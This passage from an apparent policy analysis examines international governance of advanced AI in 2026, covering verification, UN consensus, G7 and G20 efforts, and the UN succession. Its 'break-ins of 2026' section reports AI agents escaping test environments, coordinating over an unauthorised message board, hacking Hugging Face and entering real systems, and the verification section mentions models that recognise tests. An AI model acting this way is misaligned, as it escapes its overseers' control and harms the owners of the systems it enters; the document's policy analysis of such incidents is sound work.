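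Scientific work needs much less agreement among governments. The Panel took office over American objections and within five months published a report that went further on loss of control than any text states had negotiated. The Dialogue also met. But both depend on a UN budget to which the United States owes billions of dollars, so it can weaken them by withholding money, without voting against them.

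Small groups have the same problem when the United States is a member. The G7 leaders met at Évian in France in June 2026 and had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. This was about as close as anyone has come to bringing the main Western governments and developers together, but it did not produce firm rules on advanced AI. According to Brookings, the leaders called for a safer digital space for minors and discussed incident sharing and supply chains. Their texts left out the G7's own framework for companies to report on how they manage AI risks.

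The best evidence that the United States and China can agree is a narrow deal between them on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation lists among the developments to watch. The deal fits the view of the Brookings experts, who doubted in July that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems, such as what to do when a freely downloadable model causes an incident. Such a deal does not require either government to accept global governance, but it also gives other countries no right to know what the two have told each other.

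### Whether anyone could check compliance

Amodei asked governments at the Council to work out how to verify what models can do. The answer depends heavily on the rule.

- **Reporting an incident.** Victims, employees and outside researchers can expose a company that keeps quiet. This is probably the easiest rule to check.
- **Limits on very large training runs.** Inspectors can find a big computing centre from its chips and its electricity use. To learn what it is computing, they need access to the machines or their records.
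- **Limits on dangerous abilities.** Testers need access to the model, and they face the problem the Panel described, that some models may recognise a test.
- **Limits on using AI to build better AI.** This happens inside a company and leaves few signs outside. It is also growing quickly. OpenAI put the value of its research agents' work in September 2026 at about twice its researchers' pay, leaving out shares, according to the British letter that Faisal quotes.

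Amodei's waiting period belongs in the last group, so it is among the hardest to verify in a rival country. An American regulator could perhaps enforce it at home by placing staff inside the companies, but China and the United States would have little reason to trust each other's assurances.

Governments have gained some access to AI models with developers' consent. The US testing centre has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. These agreements show that officials can examine an unreleased model without ruining a company's business. But a company can withdraw its consent, and no foreign government can check the results. Supporters of an agency are right that only outside inspectors could give every country the same assurance, but no leading AI power is on record as agreeing to admit them.

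### Whether consensus among 193 states can keep pace

The Panel's first report came 27 months after the first full draft of the Compact. At the rate of improvement the Panel describes, the performance of AI agents doubled about four to seven times in that period. The delay came mostly from the negotiations. A UN body can evidently work fast once governments have told it what to do. After they were appointed, the Panel's members wrote their report in about six weeks, and by September they had also published a brief that covered a major incident from July.

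Governments are paying far more attention to AI. It came up in 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

Attention to AI at the UN has not led governments to agree on how to govern it. In November 2026 an Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. Russia had proposed it (Antipov, *Нейросети не должны быть привилегией избранных. Россия и США поспорили в ООН*, 2026), so some governments may have been reacting to the sponsor as much as to the text. Even so, only 43 per cent of those taking part voted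 in favour, whereas both AI resolutions of 2024 had passed without a vote.

Consensus is a custom, and governments have agreed to do without it elsewhere. Member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) let a smaller council adopt technical standards by a two-thirds majority. The standards take effect unless most members object, and a country that cannot comply must notify ICAO. States could give an AI body the same procedure, but they would first have to negotiate a treaty allowing it, which would take years.

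### Whether other countries would accept a small group's rules

The drafts of the Global Digital Compact are the best test so far of whether the UN can coordinate governments on advanced AI. Mentions of the safety institutes and summits that Britain and a few others had started disappeared from the drafts within three months, which suggests that governments outside those efforts saw little reason to include them in a UN text.

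Outsiders also seem willing to accept a safety rule if they have a part in it. Barbados has no seat in the G20 and no leading AI company, yet it co-hosted a summit on AI safety. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. A Finnish minister said the summit had heeded a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" by the leaders of Finland and Norway, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Participants also asked for shared regional pools of computing power. Many governments link the two requests, so a small group that offered only the limits would probably win less support.

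Finance offers a precedent for rules that spread without a worldwide negotiation. In 1989 the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering, and more than 200 jurisdictions have since committed to its standards, largely because banks avoid places that the task force lists as unsafe. AI companies want customers everywhere, so a similar threat might influence them. It would work less well on governments that can turn to Chinese models when American ones come with conditions. Some firms have already begun switching to Chinese models because of price and access, the Brookings experts noted.

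Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI. That cannot be literally true, since nearly all of them had accepted UN resolutions on the subject, but it shows how many governments would receive a G20 text they had no part in writing.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 a group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Scientific Panel described these events in its September brief. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government database of health statistics.

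Other developers had similar accidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. Its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins during tests.

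| Arrangement | What it could have required | What it could have learned | What it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN agency with powers | Outside checks of test networks and prompt notice to victims | Causes, from companies' records | Some break-ins, if the United States had admitted inspectors |
| UN for science and discussion | Nothing | Whatever companies and victims chose to disclose | Perhaps some repeats, by publishing the lessons |
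| Agreement among developers and their governments | Shared rules for isolating tests | Near misses that companies would not publish | Repeats at other member companies |
| National control | Isolation rules with penalties | Causes, by legal order | Some break-ins, if the government had used its powers |

Whether a rule could have prevented these incidents depends on their causes. Anthropic made an ordinary mistake that somebody could have caught by checking that the test computers had no route to the internet, which requires no understanding of how a model works. Any arrangement able to set rules could have required that check, and a company could have done it alone. OpenAI's case is harder because the agents got out of environments that were meant to hold them, so a rule written in June might have required the same barriers that failed in July.

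These models caused damage while their makers were still testing them, so several of the safeguards now on offer would have come too late. The American scheme lets officials examine a model before its release, and a sales licence would be required only before the model is sold. A useful rule would have to cover what companies do with unreleased systems, which governments have mostly left to the companies.

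This reflects poorly on voluntary agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all taken part in the 2023 Bletchley arrangement on safety testing. But that arrangement was meant to find out whether models were dangerous, and few people then expected the test itself to cause the harm.

National control gives the strongest tools to the government whose companies are at fault. The United States could have ordered OpenAI to hand over its records or stop the tests, but Australia had to depend on its own investigators, the company or Washington. The clearest weakness in the American position is that the country that suffers the loss may not be the one with the power to act.

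At Bridgetown, Mottley agreed that a developer should be liable for the damage when its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, according to allAfrica. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" for shutting out a company's models in an emergency. A country can impose liability without agreement among 193 states, although a small country may struggle to collect from a foreign company. The switch would help against a product that Barbados had bought, but not against an agent that came in from outside, as one did in Australia.

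The UN's contribution was the Panel's account of the Hugging Face attack, which gave every government the same information about two months later. Two months is quick for diplomacy but slow for a company trying to protect its systems. Guterres's proposal on near misses would improve on this if companies had to report within days, in a common format, and if governments outside the leading AI powers also received the reports.

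### The next Secretary-General

Guterres gave states a year to develop the framework, and he leaves office on 31 December 2026. In September, seven candidates were running to succeed him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*. One of them, Rafael Grossi, runs the IAEA, the model for most proposals to inspect AI. Another, María Fernanda Espinosa, called for robust regulation of AI as president of the General Assembly, years before ChatGPT.

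Kossaify (2026) reported in *Why the world is still waiting for its next UN secretary-general* that the UN still had no successor to António Guterres on 17 November. The General Assembly appoints the secretary-general on the Security Council's recommendation, so the United States and China can each veto any candidate. A candidate who campaigned for an AI agency against firm American opposition would be unlikely to be appointed. Massoud (2026) points out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?* that the UN Charter has no provision for what happens if the Council cannot agree.

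The next Secretary-General will have less money than Guterres had. Lederer (2026) reports in *What will the next leader of the UN need* that the financial crisis has forced budget cuts, and that officials are trying to merge agencies and eliminate hundreds of the tasks governments have given the Secretariat. The new Secretary-General could keep pressing for the AI framework or quietly drop it, in the same year that governments review the Compact and Britain seeks its own agreement through the G20.
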